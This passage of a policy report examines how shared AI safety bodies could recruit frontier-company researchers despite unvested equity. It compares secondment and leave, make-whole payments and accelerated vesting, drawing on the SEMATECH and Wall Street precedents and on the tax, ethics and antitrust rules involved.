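Data on people who accept offers leaves out those who refuse, so a shared safety body should also compare acceptance rates just before and just after large vesting dates. It could list suitable candidates and randomly choose which to approach a month before the date and which a month after. Without random selection, recruiters might hold back their favourite candidates until after the date, which would skew the comparison. Candidates approached early would need to start before the date, because otherwise they could accept and wait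 for their shares to vest.

A body would need about 80 offers in each group to reliably detect a difference between 20% of candidates accepting before a vesting date and 40% accepting after it. Few institutes make that many offers to senior researchers, so several would have to pool their records. The vesting instalment also has to be large. When a grant vests quarterly, one date changes the forfeiture in the worked example by only about a tenth, which a candidate might reasonably ignore.

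Comparing candidates who joined the same company at different times avoids that difficulty, because the amounts they forfeit can differ widely. If early and late recruits accept offers at similar rates, unvested equity is probably not the main obstacle. But earlier recruits also have more vested wealth and probably more senior jobs, so the recruiter should compare people who do similar work and, if they are willing to say, have similar savings.

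A recruiter can also ask each candidate which of three versions of the job they would accept: the ordinary offer, one that preserves their unvested equity, or one that preserves the equity and adds better access to models and computing power. Someone who would accept only the third needs better research access, which a make-whole payment won't provide. Candidates may exaggerate the importance of money if they think it will get them a payment, so the recruiter should tell them, truthfully, that their answers won't affect the offer.

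| Likely obstacle | What the recruiter would see | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Unvested equity | Candidates with less to forfeit accept more often, and resignations follow vesting dates | Preserving or replacing the grant |
| Lower pay | Even candidates with little unvested equity refuse | A higher salary or a shorter appointment |
| Access to models and computing power | Candidates refuse even if they can keep their equity | Access agreements with companies |
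| Influence inside the company | Interest rises after a candidate loses an argument or a role | Staying in touch after a refusal |
| Fear of falling behind | Candidates prefer six months to two years | A guaranteed return to the company |
| Plans to donate equity | Candidates compare their work with what their shares could fund | A secondment that keeps the grant vesting |

Most candidates will have more than one of these reasons. The recruiter should record them when a candidate refuses and check a year later where that person works. Someone who cited forfeited equity when turning down an institute, but then joined a nonprofit that didn't replace it, probably had another reason for refusing.

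## Secondment and leave that keep the grant alive

A researcher can work for a shared body without resigning from the company, either on secondment or on unpaid leave. The company usually keeps paying a researcher on secondment, while the shared body temporarily employs and pays one on leave. In both cases the researcher remains a company employee, so they may be able to keep their unvested equity.

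### What counts as continuous service

Whether the equity survives depends on how the company's equity plan defines *continuous service*, the condition that an employee must keep meeting for units to vest. American plans commonly allow for approved leave in one of these ways:

- Service continues, and units keep vesting on schedule.
- Service continues, but vesting stops during unpaid leave unless the company decides otherwise.
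- Service continues for a limited time, often 90 days. After that, the company can treat the employee as having left, unless a law or contract guarantees their job back.

Many plans leave the details to a separate leave policy, which the company can change more easily than the plan. A recruiter therefore needs to see both. Where the board can set each award's terms, as at SpaceX, a researcher might get continued vesting just by asking, but should get the answer in writing before the leave starts.

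Some large technology companies already let restricted stock units (RSUs) vest during unpaid leave. *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), a legal opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, describes a typical case that the US Office of Personnel Management built from the policies of several companies it spoke to. In that case, RSUs vest every quarter for three years on the sole condition that the employee still works for the company, and someone on approved leave meets that condition. The opinion also mentions companies whose RSUs can vest even after employment ends, so a candidate with such a clause may not need leave at all.

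### Two years away in the worked example

The table shows what would happen to the 125,000 unvested units in the worked example if the researcher spent the next two years at a shared body.

| How the company treats the assignment | Units that vest while away | Unvested units at the end | Loss from resigning at the end, at $83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vesting continues | 100,000 | 25,000 | $2.1 million |
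| Vesting pauses | 0 | 125,000 | $10.4 million |
| Assignment counts as departure | 0 | 0 | Nothing more, since all 125,000 went at the start |

If vesting continues, the researcher receives shares worth $8.3 million while away. The company bears the cost because it gives up the shares and gets no work in return.

If vesting pauses for two years, a researcher who returns loses no shares, but the last of them vest six years after the grant instead of four. Unlike delayed cash pay, the unvested shares keep rising or falling in value with the company. The main drawback is that more of the researcher's wealth is tied to one company for longer, and they can't use it to top up a lower salary.

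A company will often prefer to pause vesting, because the researcher then has $10.4 million in unvested equity to come back for. If vesting continues, only $2.1 million is left at stake after two years, so the researcher could more easily decide to stay at the shared body. One compromise is to pause vesting and credit the two years only when the researcher returns, with all 100,000 shares vesting that day.

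Continued vesting for a few researchers would cost a frontier company little compared with what it pays its staff overall. Five researchers with this grant would receive $41.5 million in shares over two years, less than 2% of OpenAI's stock-based pay for the third quarter of 2026 alone. Losing five experienced researchers for two years might well matter more to the company.

If a grant's original terms would have cancelled the units and the company later changes them so the units keep vesting, it may have to record the units at their current value. For 100,000 units granted at $20 and now worth $83, that would raise the accounting expense from $2 million to $8.3 million. A company that expects to lend people out would do better to put continued vesting into its grants from the start.

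### Tax rules on long leave

US tax law limits how long an employee on leave can keep the special treatment of incentive stock options. It counts the employee as still employed for three months, or for longer if a law or contract guarantees their job back. Without a guarantee, the employee has another three months after that to exercise the options before they lose that treatment. Someone who starts a two-year leave in January without a guarantee would therefore have until about the beginning of July, even if the company still considers them an employee.

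The American rules on deferred pay set a similar limit of six months, again extended if the employee has a guaranteed right to return. They seldom affect RSUs that turn into shares soon after vesting, but they can affect awards that pay out when someone leaves.

A written right to return deals with both limits and puts little burden on the company. It has to be genuine, though. A researcher who tells everyone they never intend to go back could weaken the case that they are on leave.

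The company normally has to collect tax on RSUs that vest during leave even if it is paying no salary, so the researcher should expect it to hold back some of the shares.

### The rest of the agreement

A researcher whose grant keeps vesting still faces the pay gap of $1.2 million a year. If the company also keeps paying the researcher's salary, the gap shrinks to $1 million a year, the value of the new equity the company would have granted.

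A researcher who misses two of those grants will earn less for years after returning. Each would have vested over four years at $250,000 a year, so the researcher would at first receive $500,000 a year less than a colleague who stayed, or even less if the share price had risen. A promise to keep giving secondees new grants is therefore worth about $2 million to this person. The company also needs a rule for setting the size of the grants, since its managers won't have seen the researcher's work for two years. It could use the average grant for people at the same level.

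The shared body should direct the researcher's daily work and decide what to publish. If the company's managers still rate the researcher's performance, they can influence that work without giving instructions. Many technology companies' contracts also give the employer ownership of whatever an employee invents. Unless the agreement suspends that clause, a company could end up owning a test that its employee designed at a public institute.

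The right to return should specify a level and a kind of work, because a guarantee of "a job" might mean a worse one. It should also cover dismissal, because a company that closes the researcher's team during the assignment could cancel the unvested units by dismissing everyone in it. The researcher can ask that units due to vest during the assignment still vest after a dismissal, unless it was for serious misconduct.

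Two years is a common length for an assignment, but a shorter one is easier to agree on. In six months, 25,000 of the researcher's units, worth $2.1 million, would vest, and the researcher would miss at most one yearly grant. Six months may be enough to design a set of tests, but it is hardly enough to build a team.

### SEMATECH's borrowed engineers

The American chip industry once staffed a shared body mostly with borrowed employees. Fourteen companies founded SEMATECH, a research consortium, in August 1987 to catch up with Japanese manufacturers. The Defense Department contributed $100 million a year, about half of the consortium's budget. *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, states that 181 employees of member companies held 51% of the posts in its operating divisions in September 1989.

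These *assignees* typically came for two years. Each company had between 3 and 27 of them, roughly in line with its financial contribution. The companies kept paying the assignees' salaries, and SEMATECH reimbursed them. An AI safety body could reimburse salaries the same way, but also reimbursing the equity in the worked example would cost another $4.15 million a year for one person.

A consortium that depends on borrowed staff may get the people companies can most easily spare. SEMATECH tried to avoid this by asking for engineers with five to ten years' experience who ranked in the top 10% to 15% of their field. It also promised not to hire an assignee permanently without the company's consent, so that companies could lend their best people without fear of losing them. One senior assignee told the auditors that his company screened seven applicants for every one it sent to an interview.

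The record contains few complaints about the assignees. The auditors looked at the files of 20 of them. Ten had at least one "outstanding" interview rating, six had nothing better than "acceptable", and four had no rating on file. Five of the six weaker candidates joined while SEMATECH was expanding quickly. Of the first 41 assignees to leave, only three went back because they didn't fit in.

By 1992, assignees made up about 60% of SEMATECH's technical staff. GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992) reports that executives on the consortium's technical advisory board generally rated the assignees' quality as high or very high. Those executives came from the companies that had chosen the assignees, so they weren't neutral judges. SEMATECH had rejected only a handful of applicants by 1989, either because the companies chose well or because it wasn't in a position to be selective.

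The auditors also interviewed 19 of the 79 assignees who returned to their companies between June 1990 and May 1991. Almost all said they would make the same choice again, and 13 considered the experience valuable for their careers. Once a shared AI body has its own former secondees, it could use results like these to reassure candidates who fear falling behind. However, these interviews excluded people who did not return to their companies, and eight of the first 41 assignees to leave had retired or resigned from theirs.

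SEMATECH's members sent engineers partly to learn, and the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) expected returning assignees to bring back technical knowledge. Secondees to an AI safety body that tests several companies' unreleased models could take home better testing methods, but the body would have to prevent them from sharing what they had learned about a competitor's model. AI companies would therefore get less in return for lending their staff than chip companies did.

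Borrowed staff can also give a company influence over the organisation. Motorola gave SEMATECH two years' notice that it would leave unless the research priorities moved closer to its interests. It was contributing $20 million a year and had 20 people on site, according to Tech Monitor. A safety body would struggle if a company could withdraw a tenth of the body's researchers after an unwelcome test result. The body could limit each company's share of the posts and require members to let current assignments run to the end.

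### The US Tech Force

The US Tech Force, a federal recruitment scheme announced in December 2025, had to deal with unvested equity directly. Defense One's *Trump admin's new 'Tech Force' aims to recruit workers to two-year jobs* (2025) reports that the government wanted a first group of about 1,000 technologists, some of them on leave from private companies. Partner companies can nominate employees for temporary government jobs. OPM listed xAI among the launch partners, and Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, joined later.

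Section 209 of the US criminal code threatened to make this unworkable. It forbids federal employees from taking outside pay for their government work, and both the payer and the recipient risk prison. If vesting during government service counted as outside pay, recruits would have had to give up or restructure their equity. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, called this an "existential challenge" because nearly all of the scheme's target recruits had substantial deferred pay (Kupor, 2026, in *Pounding the Rock at OPM*).

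In March 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that this vesting doesn't generally break the law. The employee received the grant before the government job was in view, and the company merely counts the leave as time served. The law forbids a payment only if there is an intentional, direct link between it and the government work. The Office looks for that link by weighing six factors:

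1. how closely the company and the agency deal with each other;
2. whether the employee could influence the government on the company's behalf;
3. whether the company has said that it means to pay for government service;
4. whether the circumstances point to some other motive;
5. whether people outside government would get the same benefit;
6. whether the payment depends on something unrelated to government service.

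A company that wants to stay within the opinion has to treat government leave much like other leave. If it gives health insurance to employees who go to a federal agency but not to those who take leave for other jobs, the insurance could look like pay for government work. In 1976 the same Office declined to approve an Exxon policy that calculated leave pay differently for people entering government. It later accepted Stanford University's practice of letting staff on leave keep a cheap mortgage, because staff on leave for other reasons kept it too.

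A special deal for one sought-after researcher would therefore be riskier than a general policy. The Office advised companies to make any discretionary grants before they start deciding whom to nominate. It also warned that a new grant during government service could be illegal in some circumstances, so a company can't easily promise to keep making grants while the researcher is away. It is probably safer to resume normal grants after the researcher returns, without an extra one to make up for the years away.

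Kupor points out that the opinion binds the whole executive branch, not just Tech Force. It could therefore help the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Commerce Department. But the Office assumed that the company was large, listed and in many lines of business, and that the employee was fairly junior, had a standard pay package and would have no say over policy. It expressly excluded executives and start-ups. The case of a senior OpenAI researcher with an individually negotiated grant is very different.

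The Center's small size is a further difficulty. The Office worried more about a company with a large role in a small agency than about one of an agency's thousands of contractors. The Center tests models from only a few developers, so it deals closely with each. The Office also assumed that employees would stay out of any matter affecting their company. An Anthropic researcher on leave at the Center couldn't test Anthropic's models, and might have to avoid some tests of its competitors' models. Before the Center makes an offer, its ethics lawyers should work out how much of the job the researcher could still do.

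### Other government exchanges

The Defense Department runs an exchange that also solves the salary problem, because private-sector participants' own employers keep providing their pay and benefits (Department of Defense, 2021). Participants have to disclose their finances, take ethics training and sign a statement that bars them from working on matters related to their employer. This would suit an AI researcher well, but it covers only work for the Defense Department. Congress would have to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a similar power to run its own exchange.

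The better-known Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies exchange staff with state and local governments, universities, federally funded research centres and some nonprofits, usually for up to two years. For-profit employers don't qualify, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can't lend people under it. A nonprofit evaluator such as METR might qualify, but its staff have no unvested equity to protect.

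In Britain, government departments can take staff from companies as *inward secondees*. The company normally remains the employer and pays the salary, while the department reimburses an agreed part. The American law on outside pay doesn't apply, so what happens to the grant depends mainly on the company's equity plan. The UK AI Security Institute could in principle borrow a researcher from Google DeepMind, whose main office is also in London.

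| Scheme | Who pays the salary | Could an AI company lend a researcher? |
|---|---|---|
| US Tech Force | The federal agency | Yes, on unpaid leave |
| Defense Department exchange | The company | Yes, but only to that department |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The agency, the home employer or both | No |
| British inward secondment | Usually the company, with some reimbursement | Yes |

No frontier AI company is publicly known to have seconded a researcher to a government AI institute. The leaders of the UK institute, AISI, include former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees, according to its website, but they had changed employers. The first company to try a secondment will have to settle most of the terms itself. A single six-month assignment would be a sensible test, because it would show, before anyone commits to two years, whether the ethics rules leave the secondee enough to do.

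### Evaluators inside the companies

The equity problem does not arise if outside experts work inside the company instead of its researchers moving out. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in September 2026 and promised to do it at Anthropic, a commitment Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. In November, Amodei (2026) made such *embedded evaluators* one of five principles for legislation on frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

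In October, Anthropic started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, and the company can't veto their conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks.

This gives evaluators much of the access that keeps some researchers at AI companies, and nobody has to forfeit a grant. METR still has to find evaluators, and many of the best candidates work at the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Someone on leave from Anthropic with a grant still vesting could not meet that condition. Even a researcher who had resigned would have to sell their vested Anthropic shares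 first, and the lock-up could delay that until late 2027. They could evaluate OpenAI sooner if they owned no OpenAI stock.

The first results also show how much control the host company keeps. In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR says it could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

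Embedded evaluators reduce the number of company researchers that a shared body needs, because they can watch a company's work from inside and don't have to reconstruct it from outside. A recruiter could then use scarce money and goodwill to fill the few posts that need someone who has trained a frontier model. Embedded evaluators can't replace a shared body that does its own research or compares models from several companies.

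### Antitrust limits on joint terms

In the United States, it could be illegal for several companies that lend staff to one shared body to agree on the same salary, vesting and return terms, even though common terms would be convenient. Companies that hire the same kinds of researchers compete for labour even if they sell different products, and an agreement among them to fix pay can be a crime. An agreement not to hire one another's staff can also be a crime, unless it is a reasonable part of a legitimate joint project.

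In 2010, the Justice Department accused Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar of agreeing not to approach one another's employees. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by workers over these agreements.

SEMATECH's promise not to hire assignees without their company's consent was easier to justify, since companies might not have lent people without it. A shared AI body could probably make the same promise to each company, covering only that company's secondees and only for a fixed period. A rule against OpenAI hiring anyone from Anthropic whom its staff had met at the shared body would be much harder to defend, because it would protect the companies from each other at the researchers' expense.

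The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures some protection under American antitrust law. Courts weigh a venture's benefits against its harm to competition, and a venture that notifies the government normally risks paying only actual damages instead of triple. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2015) shows that SEMATECH was still filing these notices decades after its founding. Notification wouldn't protect a side agreement on pay that the research didn't need.

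In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. According to AP, they alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Lawyers defending the companies will probably be wary of any meeting where competitors discuss staffing, even though the case isn't about pay or secondment and public statements alone may be weak evidence of an agreement.

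The shared body can avoid most of the danger by negotiating with each company separately. It can publish a model agreement that covers confidentiality, control of the work and the right to return, and leave salary and vesting blank. Each company fills in those terms without learning what the others have offered. The body should also keep the completed agreements private, because passing one company's vesting terms to another could help the companies coordinate even if they never speak to each other.

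## Replacing the equity of researchers who resign

Some researchers have to resign from their company before they can work for a shared body. The company may refuse to grant leave, or the new job may rule out any financial tie to the company, as Anthropic's conditions for embedded evaluators do. The researcher in the worked example loses 125,000 restricted stock units (RSUs) by resigning, worth $10.4 million at $83 each. Either someone else has to replace that equity, or the company has to let it vest anyway.

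### Make-whole payments by the shared body

A shared body could pay the researcher for the lost equity, as rival AI companies do. It would calculate the pre-tax value of the forfeited equity on the researcher's last day at the company and fix the payment in dollars. If the payment followed the company's share price instead, the researcher would still profit from the company's success, and the body couldn't predict how much it would owe.

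A researcher who receives the whole payment on arrival has no financial reason to stay. They could collect $10.4 million in January and resign in March. The body could demand the money back, but by then the researcher would owe tax on it and might have bought a house. It is safer to pay about $1 million a quarter for ten quarters, on the dates when the old units would have vested.

Instalments would tie the researcher to the shared body much as the old grant tied them to the company. Someone who thinks the director is suppressing an unwelcome test result might keep quiet to protect the next $1 million. The contract could guarantee the remaining instalments to anyone the body dismisses for reasons other than serious misconduct, but a researcher who resigned in protest would still lose them.

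Some of the money would go to people who would have joined without it, since candidates have no reason to admit they don't need it. The payments could also cause resentment. A researcher who gave up $5 million to join last year might work alongside a newcomer on the same salary who is receiving $10 million to replace lost equity.

Public pay rules may forbid such payments. US federal agencies can offer recruitment incentives, but these normally can't exceed one year's basic pay in total. At the $197,200 salary cap, the largest normal incentive would replace about 2% of the researcher's loss.

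### The bill for 50 researchers

Replacing 125,000 RSUs at $83 for each of 50 researchers would cost about $519 million before tax.

The UK AI Security Institute is the best funded of the existing government institutes that might pay this. Its parent department, DSIT, has allocated it £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, after £66 million in 2025/26. The Treasury promised another £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), and Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) reports that the Budget included it. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts the £120 million to $161 million. At that exchange rate, the institute will have about $483 million for the four years if all the new money arrives by 2030. Compensating 50 researchers would use all of it, including the money needed for salaries and computers.

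The American centre couldn't compensate even one researcher for the equity lost by resigning. It receives $10 million a year and recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has also lost staff and has no permanent leader.

The centre's budget may grow from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year, under a request described in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). In June, a House committee also advanced a bill to put the centre into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the authorised money separately.

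| Source of money | Amount | Researchers it could fully compensate |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute, one year's base budget | £60 million (about $80 million) | 7 |
| UK institute, additional money from the 2026 Budget | £120 million ($161 million) | 15 |
| US centre, current year | $10 million | 0 |
| US centre, requested for 2027 | $28 million | 2 |
| AI Safety Fund, total since 2023 | just over $10 million | about 1 |

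The last row shows an industry fund run by the Frontier Model Forum. All these figures hold only if the payer spends the money on nothing else.

A British payment would cost the government less than it would cost the institute. At 2025/26 tax rates, the institute would owe another $78 million in employer's National Insurance, bringing its total to $597 million. But about $322 million of that would return to the Treasury through this charge and the researchers' own taxes. The net cost to the government would be around $275 million, so the case for the Treasury to fund these payments separately is stronger than it looks from the institute's budget alone.

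### Ways to reduce the bill

The table prices some cheaper rules. Except where it states otherwise, each researcher has the same 125,000 unvested units.

| Rule | Per researcher | For 50 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Replace everything | $10.4 million | $519 million |
| Wait for one more quarterly vesting date | $9.3 million | $467 million |
| Replace only what would vest in a two-year appointment | $8.3 million | $415 million |
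| Replace half | $5.2 million | $259 million |
| Replace the units at their $20 grant price | $2.5 million | $125 million |
| Recruit people with six months left to vest | $2.1 million | $104 million |
| Pay a flat $1 million | $1 million | $50 million |

A recruiter saves more by waiting for a vesting date when a company's equity vests in large blocks. If 50,000 units vested once a year instead of 12,500 each quarter, waiting until just after the annual vesting date would save $208 million across the 50 researchers.

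Choosing researchers near the end of their joining grant cuts the cost of replacing their equity by four-fifths, although any top-up grants would add to it. Recruiting researchers with the same 18 months of service whose $4 million grants were made at $83 a share would also be cheap, at $125 million for all 50, so a lower cost needn't mean less experience.

Paying in instalments spreads the cost but reduces it only if researchers leave early. The body would pay $208 million in each of the first two years and $104 million in the last six months. If ten of the 50 researchers left after one year, it would save about $62 million.

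One argument for replacing the units at their grant price is that this covers the value the company originally promised and leaves out the later gain. But a candidate who could sell the shares as they vested may count the $7.9 million gain as part of the loss, and the studies of vesting don't show how many people would accept a quarter of what they are losing. A recruiter could ask candidates about several partial amounts before choosing a rule.

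Even the flat payment of $1 million would cost five times the US centre's annual allocation. The British institute could afford it, particularly with the additional Budget money, but the payment would mainly help persuade people who were already close to accepting.

### A fund financed by several companies

The AI companies could easily afford the $519 million, although the government institutes can't. If Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI split it equally, each would pay about $130 million, which is 5% of OpenAI's stock-based pay for the third quarter of 2026.

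These companies already support a tiny shared fund, the AI Safety Fund, which they set up in late 2023 with philanthropic partners including Schmidt Sciences and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the fund totals just over $10 million, of which more than $5 million went to 11 research groups chosen from over 100 proposals. The fund pays for projects and doesn't replace anyone's equity. The remaining money is reserved for narrowly defined research, according to the fund's Frontier Model Forum page.

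Governments have raised somewhat more from companies and other partners. The UK institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under control, had over £27 million by early 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the British government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That would be enough to compensate three researchers like the one in the worked example.

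Under a pooled make-whole fund, a company that lost a researcher would pay only a quarter of the cost of replacing that person's equity, so it might resist the departure less. It would also pay a quarter when a rival lost someone, and might consider that worth the money. Each company would therefore want the fund to be used to recruit from the others.

Companies could also threaten to stop contributing to the fund after a critical report, which would put at risk the instalments owed to researchers who had left for a shared body. The fund should therefore collect the full amount for each researcher before the researcher resigns. It should also set contributions by a public formula, such as a share of revenue, so that companies don't risk antitrust trouble by discussing pay with each other.

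### A fund financed by donors and staff

Anthropic's wealthiest employees could finance the same fund without the company's approval. In Hill's model, 598 employees other than the founders have at least $100 million each. If each gave $1 million, the fund would have $598 million, enough for all 50 researchers. Giving shares instead of cash would usually avoid capital gains tax in the United States.

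The value of donated Anthropic shares would track the cost of recruiting from Anthropic fairly well. If the share price doubled before a researcher resigned, the value of the equity they forfeited would double, and so would the value of the fund's shares. The shares would not track the cost of recruiting from OpenAI in this way. Once the fund had promised someone a fixed sum, it should sell enough shares to cover it, which would also keep the researcher's remaining payments from depending on a former employer's share price.

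Donors may well find better uses for the money. The AI Safety Fund's latest grants averaged about $455,000, so one $10.4 million make-whole payment could fund roughly 23 of them. A donor would have to think one senior researcher at a shared body was worth more than 23 projects elsewhere. Some recruits would also already have several million dollars in vested shares. In the United States, a charity would need to show that paying such a person served the public and didn't mainly enrich the recipient.

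Donor money suits a nonprofit such as METR better than a government institute. Ethics law may bar American officials from accepting it. Even where the payment is legal, the public might reasonably ask why wealthy Anthropic shareholders were paying the people who test Anthropic's competitors.

### Accelerated vesting and longer exercise periods

Under *accelerated vesting*, the old company lets some or all of a researcher's unvested units vest when the researcher leaves, instead of cancelling them as it normally would. The company pays no replacement cash, but its shareholders bear the cost because each owns a slightly smaller part of the company. For 50 researchers with 125,000 units each, the total would be 6.25 million shares, or about 0.05% of Anthropic at its listing.

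The company also loses work it expected to receive. The researcher gets two and a half years' worth of equity at once and could join a rival after a month at the shared body. *Continued vesting* is safer for the company. After the researcher resigns, the units keep vesting on their original dates as long as the researcher stays at an approved body. The researcher also keeps an interest in the company's share price, which would end if the units vested immediately and the researcher sold the shares.

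Giving researchers longer to exercise their options costs the company less but protects only vested options. If the researcher in the worked example held options instead of RSUs, extending the deadline to several years would save the $4.7 million of vested options they might otherwise lose for lack of cash. They would still lose the $7.9 million of unvested options, and the extension would not help anyone whose equity is all RSUs.

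Shareholders give up only what they would have gained if the vested options had lapsed. But extending the deadline to exercise options for everyone who leaves would make it easier to move to any employer, including a competitor. A company worried about that could offer the extension only to people joining shared bodies. The extension would mostly help early employees of companies that haven't yet listed their shares.

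### Wall Street's terms for public service

Wall Street banks have done something similar for decades. Their senior staff receive much of their pay in stock that they normally lose if they resign, but several banks make an exception for those who enter government. Better Markets' *Windfalls for Wall Street Executives Taking Jobs in Government* (2013) reports a study that found such terms at JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. Citigroup had also guaranteed Jacob Lew, later the Treasury secretary, special treatment if he left for a government job.

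The largest well-known case is that of Gary Cohn, who left the presidency of Goldman Sachs in January 2017 to become Donald Trump's chief economic adviser. CNNMoney (2017) valued everything he left with at about $285 million, but most of that was wealth he already had. The early payout for stock awards was $65 million. Another commonly quoted total, $85 million in Fortune (2017), also includes his $20 million pay for 2016.

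Even $65 million probably overstates what Cohn would otherwise have forfeited. The Rational Walk's *Golden Exit Packages for Government Service* puts the combined value of his RSUs and the shares he already owned but couldn't yet sell at about $58.5 million. Goldman delivered the RSUs at once and lifted sale restrictions that would have lasted until 2022, so he could sell everything before taking office.

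In 2014, President Obama nominated Antonio Weiss, an investment banker at Lazard, for a senior Treasury post. Lazard agreed to give Weiss about $21 million in unvested stock and delayed pay when he left, according to The Spokesman-Review. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders attacked the choice as an example of the *revolving door*, the movement of people between an industry and the government that regulates it. Weiss withdrew and became an adviser to the Treasury secretary, a job that didn't need Senate approval.

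Supporters of these terms argue that regulators need people who understand finance from the inside, and that few will join if they lose years of pay by doing so. The columnist Andrew Ross Sorkin made this case in the New York Times, while Fortune (2014) questioned whether the government needed more bankers at all. The argument for expertise is probably stronger in AI, because very few people outside the companies have trained a frontier model.

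The main critic was the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions, which called the terms "government service golden parachutes". It considered the stock a windfall rather than delayed pay, because an employee would lose it by taking any other job. Ethics experts quoted by CNNMoney also feared that Cohn's payout would leave him beholden to Goldman.

Lloyd Blankfein, then Goldman's chief executive, answered the second charge in a letter to shareholders that year. He wrote that former employees in government "bend over backward to avoid any perception of favoritism", according to Fortune (2017). He had an obvious interest in saying so. If the bank gains no favours, shareholders also have less reason to support giving departing executives millions of dollars.

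The AFL-CIO made the same point in letters to seven firms, which American Banker describes. It noted that a bank loses a valued executive when someone leaves for government, and argued that early vesting defeats the purpose of pay meant to keep people.

Whether the payment is a windfall depends partly on what the equity was for. Much of a banker's deferred stock is a held-back bonus for work done in earlier years, whereas an AI researcher's unvested equity is mostly payment for work they haven't done yet. The AFL-CIO's objection therefore applies more strongly to an AI company that vests a whole grant early than it did to Goldman.

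The bank cases also don't show that early vesting brought anyone into government. Cohn might have taken the job without the $65 million, given how much he already owned. Nobody appears to have compared banks that offer these terms with banks that don't.

### Attempts to stop the banks

The AFL-CIO took its case to shareholders. ABI's *AFL-CIO Seeks to Curb Payouts to Bankers Who Go to Washington* reports that the federation wanted six large firms, including Citigroup and Bank of America, to end these payouts. But the proposal at Citigroup for 2015, as quoted by Truthout, asked the board only to name the executives who qualified and estimate how much each could receive.

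Citigroup, Goldman and Morgan Stanley asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to let them leave even that proposal off the ballot, according to The New Republic's *Wall Street Pays Bankers to Work in Government*. Fortune (2017) reported that JPMorgan still had its provision in 2017, when the AFL-CIO submitted a proposal against it for the third year in a row.

Senator Tammy Baldwin and Representative Elijah Cummings also failed to stop finance executives from receiving payments for entering government. Their Financial Services Conflict of Interest Act, introduced in 2015, never became law. According to Truthout, regulators proposed a separate rule to stop banks from paying out early the compensation they were required to defer. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act required a rule on bankers' pay, but regulators had repeatedly failed to finish it and were preparing another attempt in 2024, according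 to *Golden-goodbye payouts on Wall Street could be at risk* (Beyoud and Johnson, 2024).

An AI company that copied the banks should expect the same criticism. It could meet the demand in the Citigroup proposal with little effort by publishing the terms in advance, along with the number of people who use them and the value of their equity.

### Would an AI company agree?

An AI company could benefit from good outside tests in a way that Goldman couldn't easily claim. The tests might find dangerous faults in its models before release, and customers and governments would have more reason to trust favourable results. The company might also find it easier to hire researchers who want to do public work later in their careers.

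Most of these gains don't depend on which company supplied the researchers. Suppose Anthropic accelerates vesting for ten researchers who join a shared body, while OpenAI refuses to release anyone's equity. Anthropic gives up shares worth $104 million and loses ten researchers. OpenAI benefits from the same improved tests and keeps its staff. Each company would therefore prefer the other to go first, even if both would be better off taking part together.

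A company could limit its risk by offering to release only a few people each year, perhaps five. It could also adopt terms that take effect only when its main competitors have published similar ones, though it would need antitrust advice first. Governments could act more directly by requiring every developer above a certain size to offer the same minimum terms, so that companies would not have to trust each other.

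The company will probably want to approve each departure, which would let it choose who tests its models. It might keep its best researchers and sharpest critics and release those it valued least or trusted most. The shared body couldn't tell, because it would see only the approved applicants. Even the company's most talented critics might soften their complaints in the hope of leaving with their equity.

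An automatic right to keep vesting would prevent most of this. The grant agreement could list the approved shared bodies and let any researcher who joins one keep vesting for up to two years while they work there. The company could delay a departure by, say, three months to hand over work, but it couldn't refuse it. For the researcher in the worked example, this would preserve 100,000 of the 125,000 units, and the shared body would have to pay at most $2.1 million to replace the other 25,000.

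## Conflicts of interest when staff keep their equity

A researcher who keeps 125,000 unvested units while working at a shared body has $10.4 million tied to the share price of a company whose models the body may have to test. If a critical report lowered that price by 10%, the researcher would lose about $1.04 million, more than five years' pay at the main US civil service cap. The researcher's 75,000 vested shares, if unsold, would lose about another $620,000. A price drop of that size is plausible, since Anthropic's shares fell almost 8% from their record within minutes on 4 December.

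The stake also gives the researcher a reason to judge competitors harshly. If a bad result for OpenAI sent customers to Anthropic and raised Anthropic's shares by 10%, a researcher with this grant from Anthropic would gain the same $1.04 million.

How much harm a conflict of interest can do depends on the work. In open research with published methods and code, other people can repeat the experiments and find mistakes. Bias is most likely to survive in the choice of topic, because nobody sees the studies a researcher decided not to do.

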